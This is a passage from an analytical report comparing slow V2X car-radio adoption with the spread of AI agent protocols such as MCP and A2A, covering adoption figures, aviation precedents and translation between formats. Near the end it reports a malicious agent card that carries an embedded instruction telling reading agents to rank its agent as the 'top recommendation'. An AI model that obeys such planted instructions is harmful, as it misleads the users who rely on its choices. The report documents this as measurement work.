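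China's approach puts more of the early cost on cities, so that a driver's first radio has something to receive. The gain to the cars themselves is harder to judge, because Chinese totals for "connected cars" generally include any car with a mobile data link, and most of those cannot send a message directly to another car. The totals are therefore a poor guide to p. Equipment from the three regions also would not work together, because Volkswagen's European radios are incompatible with the C-V2X that China and the United States have chosen.

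### Why adoption has been slow

The small benefit to early buyers explains the most, because it applied throughout the period and in every country. Carmakers would have had to charge for equipment that did almost nothing until many other people bought it too. Road agencies had a similar problem, because few cars were equipped to receive their messages. In Highways News' *US DoT issues V2X deployment roadmap*, the federal highway administrator Shailen Bhatt describes a "chicken-or-egg argument" over whether to equip vehicles or infrastructure first. Low adoption also makes the benefits hard to prove. A speaker quoted in AASHTO Journal, a publication for state highway officials, said that measuring them properly would require many equipped vehicles.

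Cameras and radar avoid this problem because they help the first buyer as much as the millionth. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new American cars by September 2022, and by the end of 2023 all 20 had done so. They also made a similar promise of five million V2X devices, but keeping it depended on other people's equipment and on the FCC. As sensors improve, a radio also has less to add beyond information about hidden hazards and other vehicles' plans.

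Regulatory reversals probably did serious damage after 2016. They made it risky to install DSRC, and C-V2X had no permanent rules until 2025. But they cannot explain slow adoption in the previous 17 years, when the whole band was available and DSRC mostly had no serious rival. Low use also contributed to the reversals, because the FCC took away spectrum partly on the grounds that so few people were using it. Faster adoption at the start might therefore have prevented a longer delay later.

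Competition between the two radios added to the risk in the same years, because a carmaker that chose the losing one would have had to replace equipment in cars it had already sold. Volkswagen's experience suggests that this risk alone need not stop adoption, at least for a company with enough cars to make its own radio useful.

Slow fleet turnover limits V2X adoption only after carmakers start installing radios. It explains why a mandate would take over a decade to cover half of encounters, but not why so few new models had radios.

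Certificates seem to have been a smaller obstacle. NHTSA put the total cost of V2X, including the certificate system, at about $135 to $300 per new vehicle. That gave carmakers a reason to wait if they could not charge extra for a feature with no immediate benefit, but it is modest compared with the price of a car. Volkswagen offers Car2X without charging owners for messages.

Mobile networks are now reducing the need for the special radio. ITS America's *V2X Application Mapping in Networked V2X* (2025) describes a shift from V2X that used only the 5.9 GHz band to a wider mix that also uses phone networks. Drivers can already get warnings about emergency vehicles and roadworks through navigation apps such as Waze. Chace cites an Illinois study in which such alerts led drivers to react at four times the distance they did with emergency lights alone, though the businesses her association promotes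 include companies that sell alerting services.

USDOT considers direct radio better for safety warnings that must arrive almost instantly, and mobile networks better for information about conditions further away. A standoff between two stopped cars falls between these cases, because the cars are close together but could wait a second for a message. An ordinary mobile connection might therefore be fast enough to settle which car reverses. Their companies would still have to agree on a message format and let their cars find each other.

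### Why aircraft have compatible radios

Aviation shows how a regulator can avoid the problem of early buyers. Since January 2020, aircraft in most busy American airspace have had to carry equipment called ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position about once a second. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the rule in 2010 and gave owners nearly ten years to prepare. The rule applied to existing aircraft as well as new ones, so adoption in that airspace did not depend on old aircraft being retired.

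Requiring radios in cars would be far harder than requiring them in aircraft. The United States has roughly 200,000 civil aircraft, and their owners already have them inspected regularly. Fitting radios to its 290 million road vehicles at an assumed $200 each would cost $58 billion. The FAA controls the airspace and the equipment required to enter it, whereas authority over the roads is divided. The FCC controls the spectrum, NHTSA sets rules for new vehicles, and states and cities own most of the junctions, so NHTSA could propose requiring a radio and the FCC could then take away the band it was meant to use.

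The FAA also had two incompatible radio links, one mainly for airliners and the other for smaller aircraft flying at lower altitudes. It allowed both and built ground stations that rebroadcast messages from each link on the other. Road agencies are trying something similar. USDOT's *ITS JPO at 2026 ITS America Conference & Expo* (2026) describes a 2026 demonstration in Michigan that combined direct radio with phone-network V2X in a single system. A car with only a direct radio would be outside that system on a street with no roadside unit.

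Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system with a rule for breaking ties, which road standards mostly lack. The system tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, devices that reply to radio queries. Most aircraft that airliners encountered already had transponders, so the first airlines to install the system benefited at once. If two equipped aircraft are on course to collide, their systems exchange messages so that one pilot is instructed to climb and the other to descend. If both systems choose the same direction, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice.

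Pilots still have to follow the collision-avoidance system's instructions. In 2002 two aircraft above Überlingen, Germany, received compatible instructions, but one crew followed an air traffic controller's order to descend instead of the system's instruction to climb. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

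## The adoption of agent protocols compared with V2X

Software agents don't need radios, spectrum or new vehicles, so their protocols could spread much faster than V2X has. MCP has done that in two years. A2A resembles V2X more closely, because a task can pass between two agents only if both use the protocol. Its adoption is also harder to judge.

### Two protocols under one foundation

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents MCP as a replacement for the separate connections that developers had to write for each new data source. According to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, announced on 26 March 2025 that his company would support MCP across its products. Toyota and Ford, by contrast, had announced incompatible radios within nine months of each other.

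Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026). In June it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the other founding companies.

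The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a rival to A2A, merged into it in August 2025. The rivalry had lasted less than five months. Software companies could settle it more easily than carmakers could settle theirs over V2X, because nobody had to replace equipment in products already sold.

MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and A2A followed in August 2026, so a company that adopts either protocol no longer depends on a competitor's goodwill. The foundation had 305 members by 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but they joined the foundation as a whole, so the figure does not count users of either protocol.

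Official standards work started later and is less advanced. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* lists an AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the US standards agency, alongside work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Some of the IETF documents are individual proposals called Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after about six months unless renewed. For example, *Agent Discovery Protocol (ADP) v1.1* (Lian, 2026), which proposes a way for agents to find and verify one another, expires on 20 December 2026.

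### What the adoption figures count

Companies can announce support for a protocol without using it. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April 2026. In the same month, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) counted over 100 supporting technology companies. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) still gave the figure as "over 150" in late August, and no higher count has appeared since. These rounded figures show no growth, although some may have occurred.

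Agentic Resource Discovery, a newer standard for advertising agents and tools on the web, shows that a standard can be announced well before it is widely used. Eleven of the largest agent builders wrote it. By 31 July 2026, API Evangelist (2026) had found nine companies using it. Seven of them had not helped write it, and none of the nine followed it fully.

Downloads are better evidence that developers use a protocol. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The number of developers is smaller, because automated systems may download the same package every time they build or test a program. Use also seems to be concentrated in a few servers. AgentMarketIndex's *Which MCP servers are actually installed?* could measure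 installations for 24,806 listings, and ten of them accounted for 65% of the total.

The official MCP registry grew by 46% between 14 July and 22 August 2026, from 16,548 servers to 24,135, but a listed server may not work (Afsar, 2026). For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own computers through npm, a large package library, and tried to start each one once. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client. Another 13.3% needed credentials, which he did not supply, and 37.5% failed to start. A few more might have started on a second attempt, and hosted servers, which made up about half of the registry, may do better or worse.

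Public A2A agents are far rarer. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards, the files in which agents describe themselves, and found 310 valid ones, or about one per 116,000 domains. The search missed agents inside company networks and cards without the fields that version 1.0 requires, so it measures how many agents are publicly available rather than how many use A2A.

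Other counts suggest growth, although they are hard to compare. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a July check of 22,341 web hosts connected with the API industry, which found 65 providers with a card. (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) A later edition of Lane's catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers, 258 of which have cards that fit the specification. By mid-November, Lane (2026) was referring to 934 conforming cards in *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*.

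Much of that increase may not come from working agents. In *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, Lane (2026) found that most of the companies he examined have a card that lists one generic skill and is served by the firm that hosts their documentation. A hosting firm could add such cards for hundreds of customers at once. Some of the cards he found in July also direct visitors to an MCP server, so their owners use A2A's format to advertise that server but don't use A2A to pass on work.

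Nobody publishes the number of tasks that agents from different companies pass to each other, which would be the most useful figure. MCP at least shows signs of heavy use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, but gives no absolute number. Resend, an email service, passed a million calls a month. Models from competing companies also use the same servers. PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*, which covers the analytics company's own server, shows that Anthropic's models made 64.8% of the calls in one week, OpenAI's 32.1% and xAI's 2.1%.

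There are named examples of A2A in use, but no figures for volume. Huawei uses it between Celia, the assistant built into its phones, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers in this way, so that users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. Software from different companies works together in these cases, but the assistant sends a request and the app carries it out, and the two do not have to settle a conflict over who goes first.

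### Why the agent languages of the 1990s did not spread

KQML and FIPA's Agent Communication Language had formats for requests, offers and refusals decades before A2A. Both also had working software, but neither became a general way for companies' programs to communicate. JADE, a toolkit from Telecom Italia, let developers build agents that exchanged FIPA messages, and a European project called Agentcities linked such systems in several countries in the early 2000s. FIPA completed its main standards in 2002 and became part of the IEEE, a large engineering standards body, in 2005.

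Part of the reason is that few agents from different developers needed to interact. Researchers usually built all the agents in a system, so they could choose any format. A company gained little if it was the only one to adopt FIPA's language, much like the first buyer of a V2X radio. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) recall in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that, before language models, many people regarded agents as a niche or "exotic" part of computer science.

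The languages also left the hardest part of an agreement to each pair of developers. They defined "request" and "refuse", but not the vocabulary for the goods, places or files that a request was about. Two companies had to agree on an ontology and then write programs that applied it in the same way, which was most of the work of building a private connection. The task was even harder because KQML had incompatible dialects and FIPA relied on beliefs that no outsider could check.

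Meanwhile, from about 2000, companies began to offer a simpler substitute called web services, in which one program calls a named function on another company's server and receives a result. The caller did not need to model the server's intentions, and the server's owner could limit outsiders to a few safe functions. This covered most of what businesses wanted, such as checking a price or placing an order. It is impossible to measure how much each cause mattered, but the lack of partners and the presence of web services would probably have been enough to prevent wide adoption even if the agent languages had been better designed.

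Two of these obstacles are smaller now, because agents are common and a language model can usually work out what "the blue one, size 9" refers to without a formal ontology. Web services are still as strong a competitor. Bădică and colleagues point out that natural language brings back the ambiguity the older languages tried to remove.

### How the conditions differ from those of V2X

| | V2X in cars | MCP | A2A |
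|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of upgrading** | About $135 to $300 per new vehicle; most old ones stay unequipped | A software update | Software updates on both sides |
| **Value to a lone adopter** | Very low without roadside units | High with one agent and one tool | Low between companies, higher within one |
| **Dependence on regulators** | High, because radios need spectrum | Low | Low |
| **Rival standards** | Two incompatible radios | No rival of similar size | Main rival merged; several ways to find agents compete |
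| **Substitutes** | Cameras, radar and phone networks | Ordinary APIs | MCP, ordinary APIs and websites |
| **Who bears the harm of failure** | Anyone on the road | Users, and people whose data a tool can reach | The same people, and the partner company |

Software updates cost less than radios, but they still take work, and companies make them at different times. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 of A2A changed the format so much that it broke every program written to read version 0.3. For example, the word for a task in progress changed from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The JavaScript software kit was ready four months after the specification, and some companies take longer to update. A2A moved the standard address for agent cards in July 2025, but a year later 15 of the 65 providers in Lane's count still had theirs at the old address, which up-to-date clients do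 not check. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that only 27.9% of MCP clients had adopted the newer connection method by September 2025.

These delays last months or a few years, whereas a car without a V2X radio may stay on the road for twenty years, and its owner usually has no practical way to add one. A2A's software kits can also support the old and new versions side by side, while no update could make a DSRC radio compatible with a C-V2X one.

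The protocols differ most clearly in their value to a lone adopter. A developer who connects one agent to one database through MCP benefits the same day, just as the first buyer of a car with automatic braking did. Each new server then makes every MCP agent more useful, and each new agent gives server owners more customers. A2A offers a lone adopter less because an agent with a card needs clients that can use it. A single company can still benefit by linking agents that its departments built with different tools, and a phone maker can create a cluster of users by requiring one protocol for all apps that work with its assistant.

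The comparison with V2X is also weaker when agents can choose their partners. The earlier calculation, in which coverage is the square of the equipped share, assumes that they meet by chance. Suppose an agent wants to book a room in a city with 200 hotels, and that 1% of hotels, spread at random, accept bookings through A2A. The chance that at least one of the 200 accepts them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. But two coding agents that collide over one file did not choose each other. If 1% of coding agents had A2A, both would have it in only one encounter in 10,000.

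Most work on finding agents concerns partners that an agent chooses. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes agents that look for a partner by contacting one they already know, searching within a group of organisations that trust each other, or searching the whole internet. V2X is therefore a poor precedent for agents that choose their partners, though it is a good one for agents that get in each other's way.

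For now, regulators cannot delay A2A's adoption by taking away its spectrum, or speed it up as the FAA did with aircraft radios. Large platforms could partly take the regulator's place, as Huawei does for apps that work with its assistant. But a platform's rules apply only on that platform, and two agents that meet in a public software project may belong to different platforms.

Standards for how agents find partners still compete. A2A has no standard registry, and *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes a different format, AgentFacts, which contains signed claims about an agent's abilities, along with addresses that expire after minutes or hours. A developer can support two such formats with some extra code, whereas supporting two V2X radios requires extra hardware in every car. Competition between agent formats is therefore more likely to scatter listings across several catalogues than to stop adoption.

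The strongest substitute for A2A may be MCP. In November 2026 Anthropic made a feature called Tasks generally available in Claude, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). With Tasks, Claude can hand a long job, even a complete run by another agent, to an MCP server and carry on with other work, as 凤凰网科技's *Claude重磅升级MCP* (2026) explains. The server can also pause to ask the user a question. This covers much of what A2A does when one agent delegates to another. In online advertising, an industry body's model agents already use MCP as their main route and A2A for conversation, according to Rijo. If A2A stays small, it could be because MCP took over its work rather than because agents stopped communicating.

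The harm a failed message can cause also affects the speed of adoption. A wrong V2X message could injure people who never bought the technology, so carmakers and governments spent years testing and built a complex certificate system before deployment. Developers of MCP servers could release their work immediately, and many did so without checking who was connecting. Failures often harm the user who installed the server, but the internal company system described earlier exposed the records of customers who had no part in that choice. This difference from cars will shrink as agents gain the power to make payments and delete data. As a safeguard, GitHub can now require a user to type a project's name before an agent deletes it.

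### Can language models translate instead?

A common format might matter less if agents could translate between formats. In minutes, a language model can read an unfamiliar API's documentation and write an adapter, a small program that converts one format into another. Two agents without a shared protocol could also write to each other in English.

Samuele Marro, Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues proposed Agora, which builds on this idea, in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). Two agents that have never interacted begin in ordinary language. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they agree on a short document that describes a format for it, and each agent's model writes a program to handle that format. The programs can exchange later messages without using a model. Agents can share the document with others, so a useful format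 may spread without a committee.

In the paper's demonstration, 100 agents running on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta handled 1,000 requests at about a fifth of the cost of using ordinary language throughout. This is good evidence that models can create working formats for routine requests. Agora is still a small standard, because both agents must know how to propose a document and refer to it. It was the slowest of four protocols in ProtocolBench's test of handling many requests.

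Negotiating a format saves money only if the agents meet often enough. Suppose a message in ordinary language costs 2 cents, and agreeing on a format and writing the programs costs 10 cents, after which messages are nearly free. The agents would then break even after five messages. Two companies that trade every day would soon reach that point, but two cars that meet once on a narrow street would not.

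Without a common standard, the number of adapters can also grow much faster than the number of organisations. If 150 organisations each had their own format, there would be 11,175 possible pairs, and each pair that communicated would need an adapter. Models make adapters easy to write, but somebody still has to check them. If every pair had an adapter and 1% contained a serious error, about 112 connections would be faulty. With a common standard, developers would have 150 implementations to test, and could test each against the same examples.

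Some errors would be hard to find because two formats can use the same word with different meanings. An adapter that copied "waiting" from one company's format to another's would appear to work even if the companies meant different things by it, as in the earlier example. Formats can also change after an adapter is written. *Same Name, Different Server* found that, among MCP servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently. A model that translates on the spot has an advantage over an existing adapter here, because it could cope with many such changes by reading the current description before each call.

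Translation cannot add a commitment that the other side has not made. If a car broadcasts only its position and speed, no translator can turn that broadcast into an agreement to back up. An adapter also does not give an outsider permission to use a company's system, and it cannot make a DSRC radio receive a C-V2X signal.

The experiments with coding agents are the best available test of how much a common language helps, although they weren't designed for this purpose. The agents in CooperBench all wrote in English and needed no translator, yet most of the failures examined came from broken commitments or wrong expectations of the partner. Translation therefore weakens the case for a single message format, but agents still need agreed rules about claims and commitments almost as much as they would without it.

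### Will agent protocols spread slowly?

This prediction has already failed for MCP, which rival companies adopted within months and people use heavily. V2X started slowly mainly because it offered little value to early buyers. MCP never had that problem, nor V2X's problems with spectrum and old vehicles.

The prediction is more plausible for A2A between companies, but the evidence is thin. Few public agents have cards and no one reports growing traffic. Both would be true of a protocol with little value to early adopters, but also of one used mainly inside companies and phones, where outsiders can't see it. A2A is less than two years old, and its first stable version dates from March 2026. V2X was in hardly any cars at that age, but it also lacked the built-in support that A2A has on the main cloud platforms, so comparing their early years is a poor way to predict A2A's adoption.

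### Would wide adoption bring coordination?

V2X never became common enough to test this directly, but its standards offer some indirect support. Even if every American car had broadcast basic safety messages since 1999, two cars on the narrow street would still have had no message for agreeing which should reverse.

MCP gives firmer evidence because developers have adopted it widely. Its format works well. All 2,766 tools on the servers that Afsar managed to start had valid descriptions of the inputs a program needs to call them. But 58.8% lacked the optional labels an agent can use to judge whether to call a tool, such as whether it only reads data or may destroy it. MCP also still lets each server's developer decide whether agents can claim a file.

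A2A has a similar gap. Its cards describe skills by names, tags and examples, so choosing an agent for a task still requires a model's judgement or a company's own list, as Ghumare points out. The owners of cards may try to influence that judgement. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 cards, and their two assessors classed 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction that its own agent "should be the top recommendation". The assessors read the cards but did not test the agents, so some of the 27 may be ordinary advertising.

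Together with the results from coding agents, this strongly supports the view that adoption of protocols alone will not bring coordination. This view applies most to agents that compete for the same thing. For simple delegation, where one agent asks another to do a task, wide adoption might be nearly enough.

### Partners without the protocol

The case for a fallback is the strongest of the three, because it holds as long as any agents lack the protocol. Two agents that both have A2A may still fail to connect if one uses an old version, requires a login or is out of service. An agent may also lose a protocol, as the last Cadillacs with DSRC are about to.

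An agent that chooses its partners can easily pick another supplier, use a supplier's website or ask its user. But an agent that shares a file or a street with an unfamiliar agent has to rely on what it can observe. The ParallACT tests and the simulations by Qi and colleagues suggest that relying on observation can work well, at least when the other agent's code is finished or its movement is clearly visible.

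An agent also needs to know when to switch to its fallback. This is often easy in software. For example, an A2A server must return an error if it does not support the client's version. On the street, a car that receives no message may be near a car with no radio or an incompatible one, or the message may have been lost. It therefore needs a time limit, after which it relies only on the other car's movement.
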